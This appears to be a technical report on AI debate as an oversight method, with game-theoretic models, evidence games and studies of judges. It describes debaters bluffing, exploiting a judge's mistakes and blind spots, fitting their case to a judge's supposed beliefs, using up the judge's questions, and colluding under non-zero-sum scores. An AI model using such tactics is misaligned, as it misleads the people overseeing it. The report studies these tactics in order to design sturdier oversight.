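Suppose Alice drops out of the holiday debate and Bob alone advises the judge. Bob is wrong half the time and knows when he is. When he is wrong, he can concede and score 0, or bluff and score 1 if he succeeds or −1 if the judge exposes him. The judge loses 0.1 for asking a question, which exposes any bluff, and 1 for a wrong verdict. The results below are this report's own calculations from these payoffs, which do not come from a published model.

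If the judge can't commit, the equilibrium is the same as when Alice was there. The judge asks about half of Bob's claims, and Bob bluffs in one-ninth of the cases where he is wrong. On average, the judge loses 0.028 per debate on questions and another 0.028 on wrong verdicts, about 0.056 in total.

Suppose the judge commits to asking about 51% of Bob's claims. Bluffing then gives him an average payoff of 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so he concedes whenever he is wrong. The judge makes no mistakes, and the only loss comes from questions about true claims, which is about 0.026. As the probability of asking falls toward one half, this loss falls toward 0.025.

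| Judge's policy | How often Bob bluffs when wrong | Questions per debate | Wrong verdicts per debate | Judge's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 1 in 9 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Commits to asking 49% of the time | Always | 0.490 | 0.255 | 0.304 |
| Commits to asking 51% of the time | Never | 0.255 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Commits to asking 60% of the time | Never | 0.300 | 0 | 0.030 |
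| Commits to asking every time | Never | 0.500 | 0 | 0.050 |

The committed judge asks slightly fewer questions than the uncommitted one, because Bob makes fewer claims. But a judge who sets the probability of asking slightly too low loses twelve times as much as one who sets it slightly too high. A judge who isn't sure what a bluff is worth to Bob should therefore set it well above the level that seems necessary. Even a judge who commits to asking every time loses less than one who makes no commitment.

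If a question costs *c*, and *c* is below one half, the judge's average loss is

$$\frac{c}{2(1-c)} \text{ without commitment, and just over } \frac{c}{4} \text{ with it.}$$

So commitment saves at least about half of the loss, but the saving shrinks to nothing as questions become free.

The judge's promise is hard to keep, because once Bob stops bluffing, the questions no longer reveal any bluffs. One remedy is to let a random number generator decide when to ask. Another is to use a language model as the judge and keep its prompt unchanged even after a long run of honest answers.

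### With an opponent

Now Alice is back, and both debaters choose their answers freely. If they disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong. If the judge has no idea which, a guess will be wrong half the time, so asking a question lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1 but avoids an expected loss of 0.5. The judge therefore wants to ask immediately, even without having committed to it.

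Telling the truth is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other says. It earns a draw instead of a loss against a truthful opponent, and a win instead of a draw against a lying one. Both debaters therefore tell the truth and agree, so the judge never has to ask a question. With a lone adviser, even a committed judge lost 0.025.

This relies on the judge being unsure who is right after a disagreement. If the judge would instead assume, without asking, that whoever says Alaska is right, both debaters say Alaska even when the right answer is Bali. This is the same kind of equilibrium as the one in which Bob never argued for Bali, and it is fragile because the judge would have reason to ask if debaters occasionally said Bali by accident, equally often whichever answer was right. A promise to ask after every disagreement also removes this equilibrium, and the judge never has to ask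 because the debaters then never disagree.

The result changes when debaters are assigned sides. Suppose Bob has to argue for Bali even when it is the wrong answer, and conceding gives him a payoff of −1, the same as being exposed. If the judge asks with probability *p*, his expected payoff from bluffing is 1 − 2*p*. This is better than −1 whenever *p* is below 1, so even a judge who asks 90% of the time doesn't deter him. If the judge always asks, Bob gets −1 either way and has no reason to prefer conceding to bluffing.

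The judge gains little from committing to a rule here. If Bob always bluffs, half of his claims are false, so the judge wants to ask every time anyway. For occasional questions to deter bluffing, the designer has to make being exposed worse for Bob than conceding. For example, if Bob's payoff were −1 for conceding and −3 for being exposed, his expected payoff from bluffing would be 1 − 4*p*, and asking slightly more than half the time would again be enough to deter him.

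### Two arguments about five facts

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein study which rules a listener should commit to when there is time for only a little evidence. In their model, a question has five aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters. The debaters know which side each aspect supports, and the listener wants to rule for whoever has the majority. A debater can raise only aspects that support their own side and can't lie about them. There is time for two arguments in total.

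A good rule leads to the wrong verdict in as few as possible of the 32 combinations of aspects. Suppose only one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable aspects. The listener is then wrong in the ten combinations where exactly two aspects favour that debater.

The listener can do better by dividing the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with at least three favourable aspects can always meet this requirement. A debater with only two can meet it in four combinations, so the rule makes four mistakes.

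If both debaters speak at the same time, with one argument each, the best rule makes five mistakes. If they speak in turn, the best rule makes only three. One such rule is the following:

| First debater argues | Second debater wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A judge who commits to a rule for asking follows a question policy without randomness. For instance, after hearing about aspect 1, the judge asks the second debater whether aspect 2 supports them. The rule still fails for three combinations of aspects. The first debater wins when only aspects 1 and 2 or only aspects 3 and 4 support them, and loses when aspects 1, 3 and 5 do.

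The rule treats equally informative arguments differently. The first debater wins if they raise aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, and also if they raise aspect 3 and the second replies with aspect 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has a pair of aspects like this.

They suspect that people have a similar intuition. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better, based on an expert's reports for the five weekdays. The opponent has just cited Tuesday's report. The student can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favour the student's side. About 69% preferred Wednesday's. Replying with Thursday's might seem to concede that Wednesday's report supports the other side.

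The listener doesn't need to commit to the rule in order to follow it. Given how the debaters play, if the second debater answers aspect 1 with aspect 2, the second debater is probably right, because the first has only a one in five chance of being right. If the reply is aspect 3, the first debater is right three times out of four. The listener is therefore willing to give the verdicts in the table.

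But the same game has another, quite natural equilibrium, in which the debaters go through the aspects in order. The first debater raises the first favourable aspect, the second replies with the next one that supports their own side, and the listener draws conclusions from the ones they skip. The listener makes seven mistakes in this equilibrium. Commitment rules it out, though it doesn't improve on the best equilibrium. Once the listener has fixed the rule, the debaters play a zero-sum game, and the listener makes three mistakes in every equilibrium.

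The restriction to single arguments matters even more than the choice of rule. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the listener would never be wrong if the first debater had to name three favourable aspects and the second could win by showing that one of them was not favourable. This procedure requires one claim and at most one piece of evidence. As in Kovařík and Carey's dog's ear example, a larger claim gives the opponent something to attack.

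### One check, chosen by the judge

In that model the debaters supply the evidence and the listener doesn't look anything up. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, instead let the listener check a fact. A single speaker, who can say anything, wants the listener to say yes. The right answer depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener has time to check one.

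For example, a worker has held two jobs. His performance in each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and an employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The employer has time to interview only one former boss, who will reveal the number for that job. If the employer always interviews the first boss, he should hire the worker when the number is at least ½, and he will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the worker chooses which boss the employer interviews, and is hired when the number is at least ⅔, the employer is wrong only one-sixth of the time. No other rule does better, even a randomized one.

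Randomness helps when neither fact means much without the other. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if they do. Suppose each witness names one of ten possible times, and all 100 pairs are equally likely. The witnesses agree in ten of these pairs.

A judge who always believes the lawyer makes ten mistakes in 100 pairs. The best rule without randomness reduces this only to nine. But the judge can ask the lawyer what time each witness gave and then toss a coin to decide which witness to question. If the witnesses agree, at least one of the lawyer's two answers is false, so the coin toss catches him at least half the time and reduces the average to five mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, explain that randomness leads the speaker to reveal more than the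 listener will verify.

The L-principle limits how well any rule can do. Suppose one worker was good in both of two jobs, a second was good only in the first job, and a third only in the second. The employer wants to hire only the first worker, who says he was good in both jobs. If the employer interviews only the first boss, the second worker could make the same claim and pass. If the employer interviews only the second boss, the third worker could do the same. If the employer turns everyone away, the first worker is wrongly rejected. So the probabilities of a mistake about each of the three workers must add up to at least 1.

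Glazer and Rubinstein use this principle to show how to calculate the best rule for any finite problem with two aspects. The listener never needs a random device more complicated than a fair coin, and the probability of a mistake under the best rule is at most one-third.

They also prove that the listener doesn't need to commit. In the witness example, a lawyer whose witnesses agree can choose at random between the false claims that get one of the two times right. About 10% of the claims the judge hears are then false. Questioning either witness lowers the chance of a mistake to 5%, so the judge is willing to toss a coin to choose between them without having committed to it.

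Bob's bluffs seemed to require the judge to commit to a rule for asking, but the lawyer's don't, because the lawyer has nothing to lose. If the judge catches him bluffing, the suspect stays in custody, as he would have if the lawyer had conceded. The lawyer therefore bluffs every time, and the judge always has something to look for. The listener also loses nothing by checking, and is limited only by how many facts there is time to check. Bob, by contrast, can avoid a penalty by conceding, and once he does, the judge would lose something by asking questions and find nothing.

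### Evidence chosen by the speaker

A judge who has no time to check anything must rely on what the speaker chooses to show. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, the judge sees one piece of genuine evidence and says yes or no. They prove that randomizing the answer never helps the judge, and that in any finite problem the judge would be willing to follow the best rule even without committing to it in advance.

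In their example, a television producer is looking for a guest with strong views. The candidate may be a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender (0.3) or ignorant (0.3). A pretender can sound like a hawk or a dove, while an ignorant candidate can only stay silent.

A producer who takes statements at face value notices that a candidate who sounds like a dove is more likely to be a pretender than a dove. The same is true of a candidate who sounds like a hawk, so this producer invites nobody and is wrong 40% of the time. A better rule is to invite anyone who sounds like a hawk or a dove. This rule is wrong only when the candidate is a pretender, which happens 30% of the time.

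The producer is willing to follow this rule if the pretender sounds like a hawk half the time and like a dove the other half. Someone who sounds like a dove then has a four in seven chance of being one. If the pretender always imitated doves, the producer would want to reject anyone who sounded like a dove. The equilibrium exists because the pretender doesn't mind which to imitate, but it requires a fairly even split between the two. A producer who can commit to the rule doesn't need the pretender to split them this way.

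### A third verdict

The result depends on the listener having only two possible decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein give a numerical example with three, which can be described as the sale of a used car. The car has a 40% chance of being in perfect condition and a 60% chance of having been repaired. If it has been repaired, the seller has the bill and can show or hide it. The buyer can pay the full price, pay a lower price or walk away. The buyer's payoff is 1 for paying the price that matches the car's condition, −1 for paying the other price and 0 for walking away. The seller prefers the full price to the lower one, and any sale to none.

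The buyer should commit to paying the lower price if there is a bill and walking away if there isn't. A seller with a repaired car then shows the bill, and the buyer gets 0.6 on average. But when a seller shows no bill, the buyer knows that the car is perfect and wants to pay the full price. If sellers expect this, they hide their bills. Without commitment, the buyer gets only 0.2 in any equilibrium.

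A judge in an AI debate may also have a third option, which is to refuse to give a verdict. Kovařík and Carey's judge can disregard a debate that looks uninformative, much as the buyer can walk away. Hörner and Onuchic's judge could expose the quack by threatening to choose neither speaker. The threat is useful, but the judge may not want to carry it out when the time comes.

### When commitment adds nothing

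*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends the result to rewards that can take many values. An agent decides which pieces of verifiable evidence to disclose, and a principal then chooses the agent's reward. The principal wants the reward to match what the agent deserves, while the agent always wants it to be as high as possible. Under natural conditions, the principal does equally well with or without commitment.

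In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor according to his value. There is a 50% chance that he has no evidence, in which case his value is 60. There is a 25% chance that he has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90, and a 25% chance that he has bad news and is worth 30. Without commitment, he shows good news and gets 90. He hides bad news, so the dean pays anyone who shows nothing the average value of that group:

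$$\frac{0.5 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 30}{0.75} = 50$$

The dean can't do better by announcing salaries in advance. To persuade professors to disclose bad news, the dean would have to pay them at least as much for it as for showing nothing. But professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move both salaries in the wrong direction. The best salaries to announce are still 90 and 50.

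The theorem needs a condition called truth-leaning. When the whole truth and a partial truth bring the same reward, the agent prefers the whole truth, and there is a tiny chance that he tells the whole truth regardless. Without this condition, the dean might ignore all evidence in equilibrium. For instance, if some professors had both an accepted paper and a rejected one, the dean could assume anyone who unexpectedly showed an acceptance was hiding a rejection. Truth-leaning rules this out, because professors with only an acceptance would sometimes show it anyway.

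Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent, which in the United States bars courts from holding a defendant's silence against them. In an evidence game, a principal who commits to the best rule treats silence the same way as one who can't commit, so promising to ignore silence can't help. Similarly, a judge in a debate would gain nothing by promising to treat missing evidence as innocent, as the judge in feature debate in effect does. The result concerns only the accuracy of the verdict, and a legal system may have other reasons to protect silence.

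Commitment becomes valuable again if the agent doesn't always want more. Hart and colleagues describe a dean who faces two equally likely types of professor. One has no evidence and is worth 60. The other has bad news, is worth 30 and wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the professor with bad news hides it and the dean pays both types 45. If the dean commits to paying 35 for bad news and 65 for no evidence, both salaries are 15 away from 50, so the professor with bad news has no reason to hide it. The dean then misses each professor's value by 5 instead of 15. Without the commitment, the dean would pay only 30 after seeing the bad news, so the professor would hide it.

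*Mechanisms With Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves a similar result for a class of problems with any number of agents. Without commitment or randomness, the principal can get the same payoff as under the best rule with commitment. The proof constructs a separate disclosure game between the principal and each agent, and shows that the agents' strategies in these games also form an equilibrium of the full problem with this payoff.

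These results concern agents who choose which evidence to disclose, whereas Bob's judge pays to find out whether a claim is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that certain models of costly verification can be analysed using a related model of evidence. Commitment can still help a judge who pays for questions, as the bluffing example shows.

### Training the judge

If the judge is an AI system, its designer can build commitment into the training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks together. The verifier tries to choose the right answer, and a more powerful prover tries to persuade it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. The researchers compare games where both networks choose strategies at the same time with games where one chooses first, and find that only some versions have the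 equilibria they want.

A small example shows why it matters who moves first, meaning who settles on a strategy first rather than who speaks first. Suppose a claim is true 70% of the time. The prover always wants the verifier to accept the claim, but can supply a proof only if the claim is true. The verifier can check any proof.

| Who settles on a strategy first | What happens in equilibrium | Verifier's error rate |
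|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It accepts only claims with proofs, so the prover supplies every proof it can | 0 |
| Neither | Either the same as above, or the prover never supplies proofs and the verifier accepts everything | 0 or 30% |
| Prover | It never supplies proofs, and the verifier accepts everything | 30% |

If the prover goes first, it has no reason to supply proofs. Without them, the verifier's best response is to accept every claim, because most claims are true. If the prover supplied a proof whenever it could, the verifier would accept only 70% of claims. If the verifier goes first, it can insist on a proof, which is the same advantage Bob's judge gets from committing. If neither goes first, insisting on proofs is still an equilibrium, but training may not find it.

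In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) generalise this framework to several provers and compare protocols for the exchange between the networks. They test these protocols on a toy problem about whether two graphs have the same structure, and on a task in which language models check computer code.

A designer can approximate a verifier that announces its strategy first by training the prover network thoroughly against each version of the verifier network before changing the verifier. Updating both at the same rate is closer to simultaneous play. If the designer also penalises the verifier for each question, the problem with Bob can return, because the verifier learns to ask less as the prover stops bluffing.

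Freezing the verifier's weights stops it from drifting in this way, but gives the prover a fixed target whose weaknesses it can learn. Anil and colleagues tested this risk on their algorithmic tasks by freezing the verifier and optimising the prover's messages directly to convince it. They report that the verifier remained reliable.

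## How debaters use what the judge's questions reveal

A prover needs many attempts to learn the weaknesses of a frozen verifier, but a human judge can reveal one with a single question. If a judge asks how quickly a passport could arrive, both debaters learn that the judge doesn't know, and a dishonest debater can safely lie about it. Debaters can also influence what the judge asks, so that the judge uses up questions on things that don't matter.

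### What a question gives away

Suppose Alaska is the right answer. Alice argues for it and Bob argues for Bali, with one argument each. Every judge mistakenly believes either that a two-week passport service exists or that Alaska is still snowed in during June, and the two mistakes are equally common. Bob wins if he builds his argument on the judge's mistake, unless Alice corrects it, and her corrections work with probability *r*. The judge's mistake is private information until a question about passports or snow reveals it. This example and its numbers are original to this report. It leaves out anything the judge learns from the reply, to isolate the effect of the disclosure.

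If Alice speaks first and the judge has asked nothing, she has to guess which mistake to correct. Bob then uses the other one and wins half the time. If a question has revealed the mistake, she corrects that one, and Bob wins only when the correction fails. If Alice speaks last, she can hear which mistake Bob is relying on, so the question helps only Bob.

| | Bob wins if the mistake is hidden | Bob wins if a question reveals it |
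|---|---|---|
| Corrections work 80% of the time, Alice speaks first | 50% | 20% |
| Corrections work 80% of the time, Alice speaks last | 10% | 20% |
| Corrections work 40% of the time, Alice speaks first | 50% | 60% |
| Corrections work 40% of the time, Alice speaks last | 30% | 60% |

If a coin toss decides the order, Bob wins with probability ½ − *r*/4 when the mistake is hidden and 1 − *r* when it is revealed. Revealing the mistake therefore favours the truth only if corrections work more than two-thirds of the time.

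Irving and colleagues worry that corrections might often fail because of belief bias, the tendency to evaluate arguments by what one already believes rather than by their logic. A correction may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues think optimal debaters would probably try to influence this bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. The two-thirds threshold is a small version of that condition.

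### Do corrections work, and do debaters exploit mistakes?

People seem to correct some of their mistakes when they read a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the debates corrected more mistakes than they created.

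Language models gave mixed results as judges. The researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Accuracy among these judges fell after the debate from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges were silent in both the human and the AI debates, so the experiment measures whether debate can correct a judge's mistake, but not what happens after the judge's question reveals it.

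Debaters in training may not need questions to find a judge's weaknesses, because they can face the same judge thousands of times. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a debater learned only slowly to convince the judge of a true solution. Pointing out mistakes and exploiting the judge's blind spots seemed much easier to learn. The researchers think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless the designer restricts them.

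In another experiment, debaters read a description of the judge before they chose a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) questioned four language models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then wrote a judge persona that conflicted with the model's own answer. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice.

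The models chose the side opposed to their original answer much more often after reading a persona than without one. The difference was significant at p < 0.0001, both in debate and in consultancy, where a single adviser argues to a judge who asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

These results show that models will fit their case to a judge's supposed beliefs, but not that this wins debates. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the persona. The models did better when they defended their original opinions. This may be because Haiku shared those opinions, since it picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on any given question. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed right answers. It also told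 the models far more about the judge's supposed beliefs than a question would. The judge asked questions only in consultancy, after the model had already read the persona and chosen a side.

A hint about the judge had little measurable effect in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions while Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 dialogues. When the researchers told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted it in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

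### Hiding what the judge thinks

The simplest remedy is not to tell the debaters what the judge believes. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters. In a New York University study, by contrast, debaters could see the judge's credences, the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. Carro and colleagues didn't compare hidden beliefs with visible ones, so their results don't show how much hiding them helped. Even a judge who never states a credence may reveal something about it by asking a question.

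Hiding the judge's mistake also makes it harder for an honest debater to know what to correct. When Alice spoke first and corrections worked 80% of the time, hiding the mistake raised Bob's chance of winning from 20% to 50%.

Hiding the judge's beliefs also affects which answers the debaters choose, much as keeping the judge's question plan secret does. Debaters who can't tell what a particular judge believes give the answer that would win with most judges. Hiding beliefs therefore helps when most judges are right and hurts when most are wrong.

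A judge can instead question each debater in private, which is the arrangement that gives refereed games their extra power. But the dishonest debater may then be the only one who hears the question. In the example with the two mistakes, suppose corrections work 80% of the time, Alice speaks first, and the judge has asked only Bob. Half the time Alice corrects the wrong mistake, and Bob is then certain to win. Overall he wins 60% of the time, compared with 20% after a public question. Alice also can't challenge Bob's reply to the judge, because she doesn't hear it.

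Another option is a panel, in which one judge's question reveals only that judge's view. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. If the judges err independently, a panel is less likely than a single judge to accept a lie that each judge has a less than 50% chance of believing, but more likely to accept one that each has a more than 50% chance of believing. For example, if each judge has a 40% chance of believing a lie, a panel of three accepts it 35% of the time and a panel of seven 29% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a panel of three accepts it 65% of the time.

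Carro and colleagues tested panels by regrouping the verdicts of people who had read the debates. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, a gain of about 19 percentage points, only three more than for a single judge. Confidence was a useful weight because judges who rated theirs at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same data.

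Letting the judges talk to each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people discussed the debate and 62.2% afterwards. In panels of three copies of the same language model, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge that was alone in holding the wrong answer. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. Larger panels also take more human time, which debate is meant to save.

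### Using up the judge's questions

A debater who doesn't know what the judge believes may still be able to predict what the judge will ask. In the feature debate with ten features all equal to 1, five rounds and five questions about the missing features were enough to make the judge certain of the truth.

Suppose the judge instead always asks about the latest alarming claim. The opponent has five claims that sound serious but have no bearing on the answer, and makes one in each round. The judge has to ask about each claim to see that it is harmless, and gives it no weight in the final belief. After five rounds, the judge has no questions left and five features are still hidden. The judge's belief is 1/32, as it would be without any questions, and both debaters give that answer. This tactic differs from stalling, which wastes the honest side's turns rather than the judge's questions.

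These calculations, too, are worked out here. With *N* rounds, *Q* questions and *K* features that must all be 1, an opponent who makes *A* alarming claims uses up *A* questions, as long as *A* is no larger than *Q*. The judge can then be sure of learning the truth only if

$$N + Q - A \ge K$$

If the opponent has at least *Q* such claims and enough turns to make them, the condition becomes *N* ≥ *K* again, the same as with a silent judge.

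Other ways of choosing the five questions do better against the same opponent:

| How the judge chooses questions | Hidden features revealed, out of five | Judge's final belief | Debaters' optimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest alarming claim | 0 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Draw at random from the alarming claims and the hidden features | 2.5 on average | At most 1/8 in half of debates, at least 1/4 in the rest | 1/8 to 1/4 |
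| Let the debaters take turns nominating questions, with a coin toss for who starts | 2 or 3 | 1/8 or 1/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Go through a list written before the debate, skipping what is already known | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the judge picks features to ask about at random, the opponent can't decide what the judge asks, but every alarming claim makes the judge less likely to pick a hidden feature. The chance of picking all five hidden features is 1 in 252.

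When the debaters nominate questions, the honest one names hidden features and the dishonest one names harmless claims, so the judge needs ten questions to be sure of revealing all five features. In feature debate, a nominated question does no more than an extra turn would. Nominations are more useful when a debater has made several claims and the opponent knows which is false, as when Bob pointed to the half of the range where Alice had miscounted the primes.

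The list works because nothing the debaters say can add to it, but the judge has to know before the debate what will matter. If the list leaves out one of the ten features, the judge may never learn about it. If debaters can lie, those who know the list also know which claims nobody will check. Drawing at random from a longer list makes these gaps harder to exploit, but the judge then needs more questions.

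### Follow-up questions with a guarantee

A judge can combine questions drawn at random from a list with follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for this kind of questioning that holds even though earlier answers influence later questions. Their setting has one AI system and one human questioner, with no opposing debater.

In their example, an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue, the organiser lists 100 requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The review then works as follows.

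1. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement from the whole list with a probability λ, fixed before the round, and otherwise picks one that looks suspicious. The AI system sees the question but not how the organiser chose it.
2. The AI system supplies the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule at once.
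3. If the check passes, the organiser multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by a fixed amount slightly above 1. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of approving a false claim.

If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the 100 requirements fails. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, then every round exposes the conflict with a probability of at least

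$$\frac{c\lambda}{100}$$

This holds whatever the AI system has said before, because its answers can't change the list or the probability of a random draw. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − *c*λ/100), the largest factor that keeps a false claim's score from rising on average. A false claim's score therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts every answer to the conversation so far.

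The guarantee requires many questions. For δ = 0.05, the score has to reach 20. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time and draws at random in one round out of five, this takes 1,663 passed checks in a row. If every question is random, it takes 332. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds would reject every schedule. Even with more time, a single mistaken check can be enough to reject a good one.

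The number is so high partly because Zhang and colleagues assume that a bad schedule might break only one requirement. If every bad schedule broke at least ten of the 100 requirements, the same formula would give 32 checks if all the questions were random, or 165 if one in five were. As with the lottery over research papers, random questions are much more useful when a false claim has to contain many errors.

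The proof assumes that the follow-up questions never find anything, so they can't make the organiser accept a good schedule any sooner, though they can expose a bad one on the first try. In a debate, an opponent who knew that one speaker's sessions overlapped could tell the organiser to check that speaker, and the organiser would need only one question. The organiser would then depend on the opponent to know about the conflict, which the random questions don't require.

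## When the judge ends the debate

The organiser who checks the conference schedule accepts it once a running score reaches a preset level. Most human judges have no such formula and stop when they think they have heard enough. Stopping is then a move in the game, like asking a question, and the debaters have to argue without knowing which statement will be the last.

### Who knows when a debate is over

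Irving and colleagues didn't want the judge to decide when the debate ends. In the holiday debate, they had the losing side resign, because a judge who feels sure may not know what the other side could still say. The debaters know which arguments are left but not exactly what the judge believes, so they may resign one sentence too early or keep defending a point the judge has already accepted.

A losing debater also has little reason to resign. In a zero-sum game, resigning means a certain loss, and the judge might still make a mistake if the debate goes on. The limit on the number of statements guarantees that the debate ends.

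In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with people at New York University. In their pilot debates, the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated their own argument. Debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing about it again. Some judges had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up.

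The researchers therefore let the judge decide when to end the debate. In the final version, two debaters have read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The judge first gives each answer a probability, and the debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. In each later round, debater A speaks before debater B. After every round, the judge comments, updates the probabilities, which both debaters can see, and either continues or ends the debate.

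### A score that charges for time

Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by their average score, which for one debate is

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally assigns to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, including the choice to hear the opening round. A judge who says 50% and stops before hearing anything scores −1.

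Under this score, judges do best on average only when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer. Reporting 80% gives an average score of −0.72 before the time penalty. Reporting 60% would give −0.85, and reporting 99% would give −1.34 because the penalty for being wrong would be so large.

Michael and colleagues add that the judge has no reason to misreport beliefs to the debaters earlier in the debate either. This doesn't follow from their proof, because only the final probabilities count towards the score. A judge who is privately 90% sure could say 60% to make the leading debater produce more evidence.

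With honest reporting, the judge's expected score before the time charge is minus the entropy of the judge's belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a belief *q* in one of two answers it is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Stopping now gives an expected score of −*H*(*q*) − 0.05*t*. Hearing one more round and then stopping gives −E[*H*(*q*′)] − 0.05(*t* + 1), where *q*′ is the judge's belief after that round and E stands for the average over what might happen in it. One more round is therefore worth hearing only if

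$$H(q) - \mathrm{E}[H(q')] > 0.05$$

In other words, the judge should expect the round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the round will either settle the question completely or change nothing, and is equally likely to settle it whichever answer is right. The rule then sets a minimum for the chance of settling it:

| Judge's belief in the likelier answer | Entropy in bits | Lowest chance of settling the question that justifies another round |
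|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 62% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | Another round never pays |

Once the judge is more than about 99.4% confident in an answer, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain, so another round is not worth holding even if it is certain to settle the question.

Below that level, the rule can stop a debate too soon because it looks only one round ahead. Suppose the answer is the exclusive-or of five hidden features and the honest debater reveals one per round. The judge learns nothing about the answer until the fifth round. A judge following the rule therefore stops immediately, while a judge who plans ahead accepts a total penalty of 0.25 for the five rounds and gains a full bit.

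Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round because a judge at 90% would offset it if their confidence rose by only two percentage points. But a judge with consistent beliefs can't expect such a rise, since anyone who expects to be at 92% after the next round should already be at 92%. The value of the round depends on how far it might move the judge's belief in either direction. If the judge is equally likely to end up at 98% or 82%, entropy falls by 0.058 on average, which is more than the penalty, so the round is worth hearing. If the judge is equally likely to end up at 97% or 83%, it falls by only 0.043, and the round isn't worth hearing. The penalty therefore discourages further rounds more than their calculation suggests.

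One debate, which the researchers picked as an illustration, shows how a judge can benefit from patience. The question was why a Russian spy in the story sold weapons to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats.

| If the judge had stopped | Probability given to the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 50% | −1.00 |
| After one round | 30% | −1.79 |
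| After two rounds | 60% | −0.84 |
| After three rounds, as happened | 99% | −0.16 |

After the second round, the judge had changed sides but asked both debaters for more context instead of ending the debate. Debater A then pointed out that the opponent's quotations came from earlier in the story, before the spy betrayed the Cubans.

### What the debaters' scores encourage

Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The two scores don't sum to zero or any other constant. At 50/50, each debater gets −1, for a total of −2. At 90/10, one gets −0.15 and the other −3.32, for a total of about −3.5.

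A higher probability for one debater still means a lower one for the other, but both now have an interest in avoiding risk. Both would rather have a certain 50/50 than a coin toss between 90/10 and 10/90, which gives each an average of −1.74. A debater prefers the gamble only if their chance of winning it is above 73%. If neither debater's chance is that high, both are better off when the judge learns nothing.

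Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may collude once their rewards are no longer zero-sum, on the principle of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." The logarithmic score makes such a deal attractive in a close debate, at least to debaters who can trust each other to keep it.

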